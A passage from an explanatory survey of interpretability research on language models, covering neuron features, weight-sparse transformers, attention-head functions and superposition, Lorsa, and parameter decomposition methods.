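Arora and colleagues' own results include neurons like this. They asked the model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose influence depended on the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron by how often its influence was greater for a random sum ending in a chosen digit than for a random sum ending in any other, so 0.5 is chance. One neuron scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1, yet its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Another scored 0.990 for sums ending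 in 7, and its description mentions years ending in 7 in texts about American presidents. The second neuron might have a single role involving the digit 7. It is harder to find a single role that explains the first, although automatic descriptions are often inaccurate.

Arora and colleagues also treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features, which helps because gated neurons can take large values of either sign. One neuron in the agreement circuit is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on some Russian nouns and pronouns. They also excluded 12 neurons from the capitals circuits because these were active on every dataset and gave no information about the task.

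Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested more directly whether units have single meanings. They scored each unit by how easily one could distinguish the texts that activate it from texts that activate other units. When they used only each unit's strongest activations, neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the latents' scores. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several internally coherent clusters.

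Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. They call a latent a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they were typically active only a third as often as the neurons they matched. Such a latent covers part of its neuron's range, which may be why it keeps a more consistent meaning than the neuron does.

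Neuron features were also more stable. A second transcoder with 32,000 latents, trained from a different random start, recovered about 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features, but only about 2,200 of the roughly 24,000 other latents. Some of what a transcoder learns is therefore already present in the neurons, and much of the rest depends on the training run.

Transcoders still had a clear advantage on specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most. The latent responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons had an average detection score of 0.988 out of 1, so a unit can score highly while responding mainly to something else.

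Groups of neurons can be more specific than their members. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without choosing a task first. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They linked neurons that occurred together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting graph into groups.

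One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Keeping them and four neurons that are nearly always active, while removing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053. The group passed both tests on 20,339 prompts in the wider collection, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

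Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so the best unit for this behaviour is the group, even though its members are ordinary neurons. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, including some for closing brackets, copying names and multiplication. But a group accounted for even one layer's contribution to the prediction on only 10.3% of held-out prompts, and for at least twelve layers' contributions on only 3.3%. The search may have missed some groups because it limited them to 128 neurons and left out the last two layers. Even so, there is no reason in these results to expect that small groups of neurons will explain most of what the model does.

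### Training networks with sparse weights

All these methods analyse networks that nobody trained to be understandable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models at OpenAI with only a few connections per neuron. This encourages separable units, because such a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates or combine many features.

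After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

The constraint gives even the residual stream a privileged basis. In an ordinary transformer, one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match, but here that would generally make many zero weights nonzero and violate the constraint.

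Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every *node* a switch. A node is a single neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one coordinate through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text.

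They trained the switches to reduce both the task error and the number of active nodes. A switch has no useful gradient, because a small change to its setting usually has no effect, so they substituted the gradient of a smooth curve. They stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

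On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit badly damaged the sparse model's performance on that task.

### Two circuits in a sparse model

The simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

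A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, and another head compares the average with a threshold. If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which may be below the threshold.

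Gao and colleagues confirmed the prediction in the full sparse model, which used too few brackets to close long nested lists. They could also make it use too many to close a flat list by putting an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake on long lists. The researchers predicted these failures from the circuit before observing them, which is stronger evidence for the description than a high score on the original task.

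Other circuits are less tidy. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers had to remove some redundant parts by hand and rescale others. Sparse weights also reduce polysemanticity without eliminating it. Some nodes in the quotation circuit kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not, and in more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

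Gao and colleagues also accept that substituting average values is a weak test of faithfulness. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on random inputs, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Their circuits do not fully pass this test. A 2026 LessWrong post raises this kind of concern in its title, "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

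Later work still pursues this approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim from neurons to single weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes another model built for interpretability research. One of its circuits links verbs such as "eat" to a hungry character who is looking for something to do. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

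### The cost of sparsity and links to dense models

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

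Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit that pattern. The researchers think better software could reduce the compute needed but don't expect sparse models to match dense ones. They hope instead to build an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same circuit patterns in larger dense models.

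Gao and colleagues connected the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a *bridge* before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also requires a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other to predict the same next token as the dense model.

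In a test with two four-layer models, the researchers changed the sparse model's coordinate for quotation mark type from "double" to "single". They converted the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

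So the bridge can find directions in a dense model with predictable effects. But a direction can control the choice of quotation mark even if the dense model computes that choice differently from the 12-node circuit. The encoder also works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the explanation omits anything the encoder fails to convert.

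## Attention heads that share functions and functions that span heads

In the sparse model's circuit for closing a string, one neuron supplied an attention head's key and another supplied its value. In every attention head, the queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies from them.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

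The match score between the current token, with residual stream vector x_i, and a token with vector x_j is

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The attention weights and the head's output follow from the scores:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

h_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

In their 2021 paper on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues named W_Qᵀ W_K the *query-key (QK) circuit* and W_O W_V the *output-value (OV) circuit*. An attention head's four matrices affect the model only through these two products, so the head's queries and keys have no privileged basis.

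Both products have low rank. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the stream has 768 dimensions, but each head's queries, keys and values have only 64. A head can therefore write along at most 64 independent directions, while a neuron writes along one.

### Heads that look like units

The best-known heads with a clear function are *induction heads*, which Olsson and others described in 2022. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head promotes "Potter" as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Potter" also contains information about "Harry" as the previous token. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head's query matches this information, and its OV circuit copies "Potter".

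*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each of Pythia-160M's 144 heads contributed to induction. One head scored 4.00 and the next highest 0.89, so this behaviour has a clear main head.

Heads with the same name can behave differently. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) asked why one layer of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads. They found that one of them responds mainly when several tokens in a row match the earlier text. When they changed the text so that only one token matched, that head's average attention to the token it should copy fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's stayed near 0.45.

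Matches in induction need not be exact either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works on rhymes. From the word "gleam" at the end of a line, it attends to the line break that followed "dream". Its OV circuit copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, but its QK circuit matches a vowel sound instead of a token.

A head's function also depends on the heads that feed it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters, followed by a third for the model to label. Early in training, the second layer's heads performed induction, copying the label of the matching character. Later, they attended to the label the model had learned for that character,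 even if the prompt paired the character with a different label.

The change came almost entirely from the first layer, whose heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, their behaviour hardly changed. The same second-layer heads therefore served both strategies, although the label "induction head" described only one.

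### One head with several jobs

Researchers often name a head after the task they studied it on, but it can behave differently on other text. In one transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs, researchers sorted about five million rows of a single head's attention weights. The head sometimes attended to the last few tokens and sometimes performed induction. In code, it often attended from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation.

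The researchers tested whether the model used all three behaviours by forcing the head to attend to the start of the text at the relevant position. The model's top-1 accuracy fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for nearby tokens.

Gould and others (2024) found that successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". According to He and colleagues, the same heads also copy tokens, help form acronyms and promote larger numbers.

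Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear example of a head with several functions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had described the head as part of a mechanism that measures the width of a line of text. It does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When the researchers applied PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each.

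Kissane and colleagues reported that over 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have more than one function, a widely cited figure. They trained SAEs on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer. Each latent's decoder direction has one segment per head, and the segment's length measures how much that head contributes to the latent. For each of the model's 144 heads, an annotator examined the ten latents with the longest segments and looked for a common theme. All ten shared a theme for only 14 heads, leaving 130, or just over 90%.

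This project found that most heads had several roles, and its annotator wrote a short description of every head, but He and colleagues cite it as a report of failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of them. The rule for a single role was also strict, since one unrelated latent disqualified a head, and eight of the disqualified heads had only one or two exceptions. But ten related latents cannot rule out a less prominent second role. The researchers ablated one head and confirmed that it both copied numbers and completed web addresses.

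It can be hard to tell whether an attention head that shows several behaviours has several functions or just one. Kamath and colleagues found heads that select the correct option in a multiple-choice question. When Luger and colleagues studied one of these heads on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples involved multiple choice. The head also helped to label the sentiment of a text and to identify the next speaker in a dialogue. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

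The latents for these kinds of relevance are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore guess that the head has one general function, though they have not described it precisely enough to test.

They also point out that a head can have several functions without superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish between its meanings. A head can write information about years along one direction and about line widths along another, so later layers can distinguish the two using only that head's output. Such a head could in principle be split into simpler heads that add up to the original, but nobody has yet shown this for the line-width head.

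### One job across several heads

The opposite failure occurs when a function appears only in the sum of several heads. For example, a model may have to complete "keep it in", "keep it on" and "keep it at" with "mind", "track" and "bay" respectively. A head that attends from the preposition to "keep" copies the same information for every preposition, so it cannot favour a different word for each. Elhage and colleagues described this limit for "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

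Two heads can handle all three phrases. At full attention to "keep", let head 1 add 1 to the score for "mind" and 0.7 to "track", and let head 2 add 0.7 to "track" and 1 to "bay". The model then gets the right answer if the heads attend as follows:

| Current word | Attention to "keep" from heads 1 and 2 | Scores for "mind", "track" and "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1 and 0 | 1, 0.7, 0 |
| on | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7, 0.98, 0.7 |
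| at | 0 and 1 | 0, 0.7, 1 |

After "on", head 1 alone would favour "mind" and head 2 alone would favour "bay". Only their sum favours "track", so a researcher who studied the heads separately would misunderstand both.

Researchers use the term *attention superposition* for cases where functions are spread across attention heads instead of each having its own head. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly (2024) constructed a toy case in which two heads implement five functions. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that heads may also have to share a function when the right output depends on a combination of several earlier tokens. A commenter objected that the toy model might be using an algorithm its designers had not understood. The same doubt applies to any claim that a function spans heads, since a bad description can make a function look scattered when it isn't.

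In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained *multitoken transcoders*, which imitate an attention layer using latents that move between tokens. Each latent detects something at one token, moves according to a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes one direction at the destination token.

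When the researchers restricted each latent to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and these latents more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. An SAE trained jointly on the values from two layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs, which suggests that some functions also span layers.

Jermyn and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that mixing heads gives a shorter description of the layer, but that description may not match how the model computes. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, still suspected that attention superposition exists but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They did not count a group of heads as an example if each head was understandable alone. Weight decomposition, a different approach, has attributed previous-token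 behaviour to several heads together.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* explains that confirmation is difficult because nobody knows the true features and computations in a language model. A head that makes no sense alone might have several functions or perform part of a larger one.

### Why ablating one head can mislead

When several heads can each do a job alone, ablating one may not reveal its role. Wang and others (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. McGrath and others (2023) found similar compensation between layers.

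Suppose head A adds 3 to the model's preference for "Mary", and head B in a later layer adds nothing. When a researcher ablates A, B starts to add 2, so the preference falls by only 1. Ablating B alone changes nothing. These two experiments suggest that A matters a little and B doesn't matter at all, but ablating both lowers the preference by 3.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the problem to the assumption that the effect of removing one part doesn't depend on the others. Heads violate this assumption because earlier heads add to the stream that later heads take as input. Normalisation also links heads, since removing one large contribution rescales the rest. Michel and others (2019) ablated BERT's heads one at a time and found that most ablations had little effect on performance. This doesn't show that most heads are unnecessary,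 because other heads can duplicate an ablated head's function or compensate for its loss.

Fixing the other heads' attention patterns at their original values prevents them from compensating for the altered heads. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to stop the model from repeating a name, but fewer than half as many when they fixed the remaining heads' attention patterns. This method measures what the altered heads contribute directly, but it doesn't show what the model would do without them.

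A backup head is different from a head in superposition. Head B can do the whole job but usually doesn't, whereas neither head in the "keep it on track" example can do it alone. Heads can also share work in other ways. For example, the outputs of several heads can add up to a function vector, which represents the task in a prompt.

### SAEs on attention outputs and channels between heads

If heads have several functions and functions may span heads, researchers need units other than heads to describe attention layers. One option is to train an SAE on the layer's output, the method behind the 90% figure. Kissane and colleagues did this for models with up to two billion parameters and found latents for induction and for short- and long-range context. A latent can combine the outputs of several heads, so it can represent a function that no single head performs.

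The attention weights multiply each token's values, so one can split a latent's value before the nonlinearity into contributions from each head and token:

Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h (e · W_O^h W_V^h x_j)

Here e is the latent's encoder direction, h indexes the heads, and the sum omits the constant. The sum shows which tokens and heads activated the latent, but it takes the weights A_ij^h as given, so it does not explain why the heads attended to those tokens. Jermyn and colleagues added such latents to their attribution graphs and found them less helpful than expected, because they could often have guessed the latents from the rest of the graph.

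Another option is to look for the directions through which heads communicate. A singular value decomposition splits a QK circuit into simple terms, which gives

√d · s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (a_k · x_i)(b_k · x_j)

with at most d terms. Each term multiplies one direction of the current token's vector by one direction of the other token's vector. If only a few terms account for a high score, researchers can check which earlier heads wrote along those directions.

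*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) used this approach to trace the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2, and identified redundant paths in more detail than earlier studies had. Merullo and others (2024) also described low-rank channels between heads. These channels link an attention score to the heads that caused it, but the directions are unlabeled. The a_k must be orthogonal to one another, as must the b_k, so the decomposition cannot give each overlapping feature its own direction.

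### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

*Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa), the method that He and colleagues developed, replaces each attention layer with thousands of simpler heads. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of a layer. Each Lorsa head first computes attention weights from queries and keys with 64 entries, as an ordinary head does. It then takes one number from each token instead of 64, and averages these numbers:

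v_j = w_v · x_j

z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

At each position, Lorsa keeps the 64 heads with the largest z and sets the others to zero. Each remaining head writes z_i times a fixed direction w_o, and the layer's output is the sum:

output_i = Σ_h z_i^h w_o^h

Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output. Lorsa is therefore like a transcoder, except that its latents take input from several tokens.

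The method splits familiar heads into narrower ones. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", and two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this Lorsa head. Other Lorsa heads respond to abbreviations in parentheses or to a person's years of birth and death.

He and colleagues also trained Lorsa on Llama 3.1 8B and prompted the model with "36+62=". Three Lorsa heads carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number for which all three are active.

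On the same kind of describe-and-predict test that Korznikov and colleagues used for SAEs, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE latents in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

He and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many units span several heads. Their main text says about 25% of the learned units do. Their appendix gives a more detailed breakdown, based on the fewest original heads needed to account for 90% of each unit. About half of the units need one head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three and an eighth need more. By that measure, about half of the units span several heads, and 25% span exactly two. The counts also depend on the 90% threshold, because a unit that is 85% due to one head counts as spanning at least two. These figures describe Lorsa's units, which may not be the units the model itself uses.

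Lorsa heads are not fully separate either. Each group of 64 shares queries and keys to save parameters, so its members differ only in what they copy. Reconstruction became much worse when the query and key vectors had fewer than 64 entries. Luger and colleagues raise another concern, that each Lorsa head can write only one direction. A head that copies any repeated word may have one general function, but Lorsa must split it into many units. Attention-output SAEs and multitoken transcoders have the same limit.

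Most latents in attention-output SAEs and most Lorsa heads are also inactive, according to He and colleagues. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that this is partly because training starts from random directions, whereas attention outputs lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace. Initializing Lorsa within that subspace sharply reduced the number of inactive parameters and improved reconstruction.

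### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

All these methods explain more about what information attention moves than about why it attends to one token rather than another. Lorsa learns new attention patterns, but each one comes from a QK circuit with up to 64 dimensions, which researchers still have to interpret. This matters for tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where most of the computation is selecting which option to attend to.

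The score s_ij depends on one vector from each token, so researchers can explain it with latents for both. If an SAE writes each stream vector as a sum of directions u_m with values z_m, then

s_ij ≈ (1/√d) Σ_m Σ_n z_m(i) z_n(j) (u_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K u_n) + bias terms

Each term pairs a latent at the current token with a latent at the other token, so with 100 active latents at each token, a single score has 10,000 pairs. The SAE's reconstruction error adds further terms. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that the factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so one can compute it without running the model.

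Kamath and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The heads that copied "Sally" paired latents at the second "Aunt" with latents for names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Removing the latents for aunts' and uncles' names from these heads' keys made the model predict other typical names for aunts instead of "Sally".

In a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option where a "correct answer" latent was active. The researchers tested this explanation by weakening the latent on the correct option and adding it to a wrong one.

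Pairs of latents can also explain attention that looks random from the words alone. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to connect a place with something that does not belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

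This head also followed the rule on simple test sentences. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Yet many of the head's examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit the rule.

Explaining one token's score does not explain its attention weight, because the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but 27% if the other scores 4, even though its own pairs of latents are the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for every token, but they have to look for the important other tokens by hand.

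Explanations of individual examples may also miss the general rule. The pairs that Luger and colleagues found for the line-width head suggested that it joins the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Other researchers have tried to find a few pairs of query and key latents that explain a head's attention in general. Jermyn and colleagues trained separate encoders for queries and keys and allowed each query latent to interact with only one key latent. They could not reproduce the original attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active latents. About 1,000 induction latents accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more latents did not improve it.

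In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use small subspaces instead of single pairs. They compare how queries and keys vary together under contrasting conditions, and use the difference to find the dimensions in which a feature of the query matches a feature of the key. They first tested the method in a simplified setting, then used it to find interpretable subspaces in large language models.

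It is unclear how large such subspaces need to be. For "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found two independent matches, one for "Mary" and one for names of aunts and uncles, so a single pair of directions could not explain the score. Luger and colleagues think that most attention functions might need only two to six dimensions, a size researchers have interpreted before, but that some could need nearly as many as a whole head has.

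## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

When researchers explain an attention score with pairs of SAE latents, they leave the model's query and key matrices whole, even though these matrices do the matching. *Parameter decomposition* divides the matrices themselves. Researchers use it to find parts of the weights that each carry out a small piece of the computation and are each unnecessary on most inputs.

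### What activation methods leave out

An SAE latent for plural subjects shows that this information is present at one place in the network, but not which weights produced it or which later weights use it. Transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer, come closer, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the original layer. A transcoder with 32,000 latents in place of 3,072 neurons can compute things that the layer cannot, so it may reach the same output in a different way. Findings about latents are also hard to turn into precise edits of the model's weights.

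The neurons and their weights already give an exact account of the network, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, consider this account too long and its parts too polysemantic. They string all the weights together into one long vector θ and look for other vectors that add up to it:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

Training builds a network's mechanisms by changing its weights, so proponents of weight decomposition think it natural to look for the mechanisms in weight space. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across several layers, but the weights that store it still form a single vector in weight space. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs that need the fact and leave it unchanged on all others.

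Countless sets of vectors add up to θ. Braun and colleagues want the set that gives the shortest description of what the network does, so each input should need as few vectors as possible, and each vector should involve few layers and directions. They call the requirement that the vectors add up to θ "faithfulness". Their requirement is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns only outputs.

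### From attributions to random masks

*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* uses gradients to estimate how much each vector of weights contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network using only the sum of the k vectors with the highest estimates as its weights. Training adjusts the vectors until this reduced network gives the same output as the original.

Braun and colleagues recovered the expected parts of three toy models, but their method doesn't scale because each vector is as large as the network. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later studied has about 28 million weights outside its token embeddings, so 10,000 vectors would contain 280 billion numbers. A researcher must also choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses, and the gradient estimates are not always accurate.

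Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divided each weight matrix separately into *subcomponents*, which are matrices of rank one. A rank-one matrix is the product u vᵀ of two vectors, and its effect on an input x is

(u vᵀ) x = (v · x) u

A subcomponent measures how far the input x extends along the read direction v, and writes that amount along the write direction u. In a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, describing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

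The stochastic method also replaces gradient estimates with *causal importance*. A subcomponent has importance 0 on an input if removing any or all of it leaves the output unchanged, and 1 if removing even a little changes the output. Small networks learn to predict these values. At each training step, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and penalises changes in the output. A second penalty pushes the importances towards 0, so only subcomponents needed for the output should keep high values.

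The pentagon code, in which each column of W is the direction of one feature, illustrates this. When only feature 1 is active, the bias and the ReLU bring the false readings for the other four features to zero. Removing those features' columns, in any combination, therefore leaves the output unchanged, so only column 1 is important. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey allowed 20 subcomponents for such a model. Training produced one subcomponent for each of the five columns and left the other 15 close to zero.

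They then tested whether the method avoids feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries produce ever narrower latents. They inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, into the middle of the toy model. A transcoder could imitate this step with five latents, one per feature, and use only one at a time. One can divide the matrix in the same way:

I = 0.4 (w_1 w_1ᵀ + … + w_5 w_5ᵀ)

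But when only feature 1 is active, the first piece returns just 0.4 w_1, and the other four must supply the rest. All five pieces are therefore important on every input. The stochastic method instead found two pieces at right angles, which are enough.

The right decomposition is less obvious in the toy model described earlier, in which 50 neurons approximate 100 ReLU functions. The attribution-based method split the matrix that follows the neurons into 100 parts, while the stochastic method treated it as a single block. The researchers prefer the single block and attribute the 100-part split to a poor choice of k, but they did not know beforehand which result to expect. The stochastic method also split the matrix into roughly 100 parts when the penalty on importance was too strong. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this to a flaw that let the random multipliers fall below zero.

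Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the two-step induction circuit in a toy model with two attention layers. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The last value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Removing one direction from the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to complete the Woods sentence with "golf" and left the Bryant sentence largely unaffected. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. With so little text, though, most subcomponents are not needed, and training can use them to build a new circuit instead of describing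 the original one. Christensen and Smith added a loss to discourage this.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random removals can miss rare combinations that do serious damage. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore introduced *adversarial parameter decomposition*, which they abbreviate to VPD, and applied it to a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

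where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. A separate transformer takes in the model's activations and predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1. If g_c is 0, the mask equals r_c, so the subcomponent may be fully present, partly present or absent. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work without it.

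Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β_1 L_adversarial + β_2 L_random + β_3 L_importance + β_4 L_frequency + β_5 L_Δ

The first two measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model. In L_random, the values r_c are random. In L_adversarial, an optimiser chooses them to make the divergence as large as possible. L_Δ is the mean squared size of the entries of Δ. The other two terms are averages over all token positions of

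Σ_c g_c^p and Σ_c g_c^p log₂(1 + N_c)

where N_c is the total of g_c^p over the batch and p is a positive constant. The first favours using few subcomponents at a time. The second favours subcomponents that are rarely important.

The frequency term is needed because a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations. Suppose a subcomponent is important at 500 of 1,000 positions. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are each important at 250 leaves the importance term at 0.5 but lowers the frequency term from 4.48 to 3.99. Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency term after seeing signs that some subcomponents performed one computation when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

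### Why every combination must be removable

Suppose that on some input, subcomponent A adds 3 to the score of a possible next token and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only tests removing all the "unimportant" parts at once could give both an importance of 0. But removing either one alone changes the score by 3. If removing any combination of unimportant parts must leave the output unchanged, both A and B count as important, and an explanation of this input has to include them.

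The same example shows why random masks may not be enough. With random masks on A and B, the typical error in the score is about 1.2 and the largest is 3. With 100 such pairs, most of the random errors cancel, so the typical total error is about 12. But an adversary that keeps every A and removes every B shifts the score by 300.

The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that merely memorise the data. For every input x, one could invent a set of weights that produces the right output on x, give it importance 1 on x and 0 elsewhere, and then add one last part so that everything sums to the original weights. The output would be right for every input when only the important part was switched on, even though the parts would have nothing to do with how the network works. This decomposition fails the stricter rule because switching on a few "unimportant" parts as well would ruin the output.

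If a decomposition passes the test, researchers can combine explanations of single inputs. If one input needs the subcomponents in set S_1 and another needs those in S_2, a model that keeps both sets should handle both inputs, because the extra subcomponents are harmless on either input.

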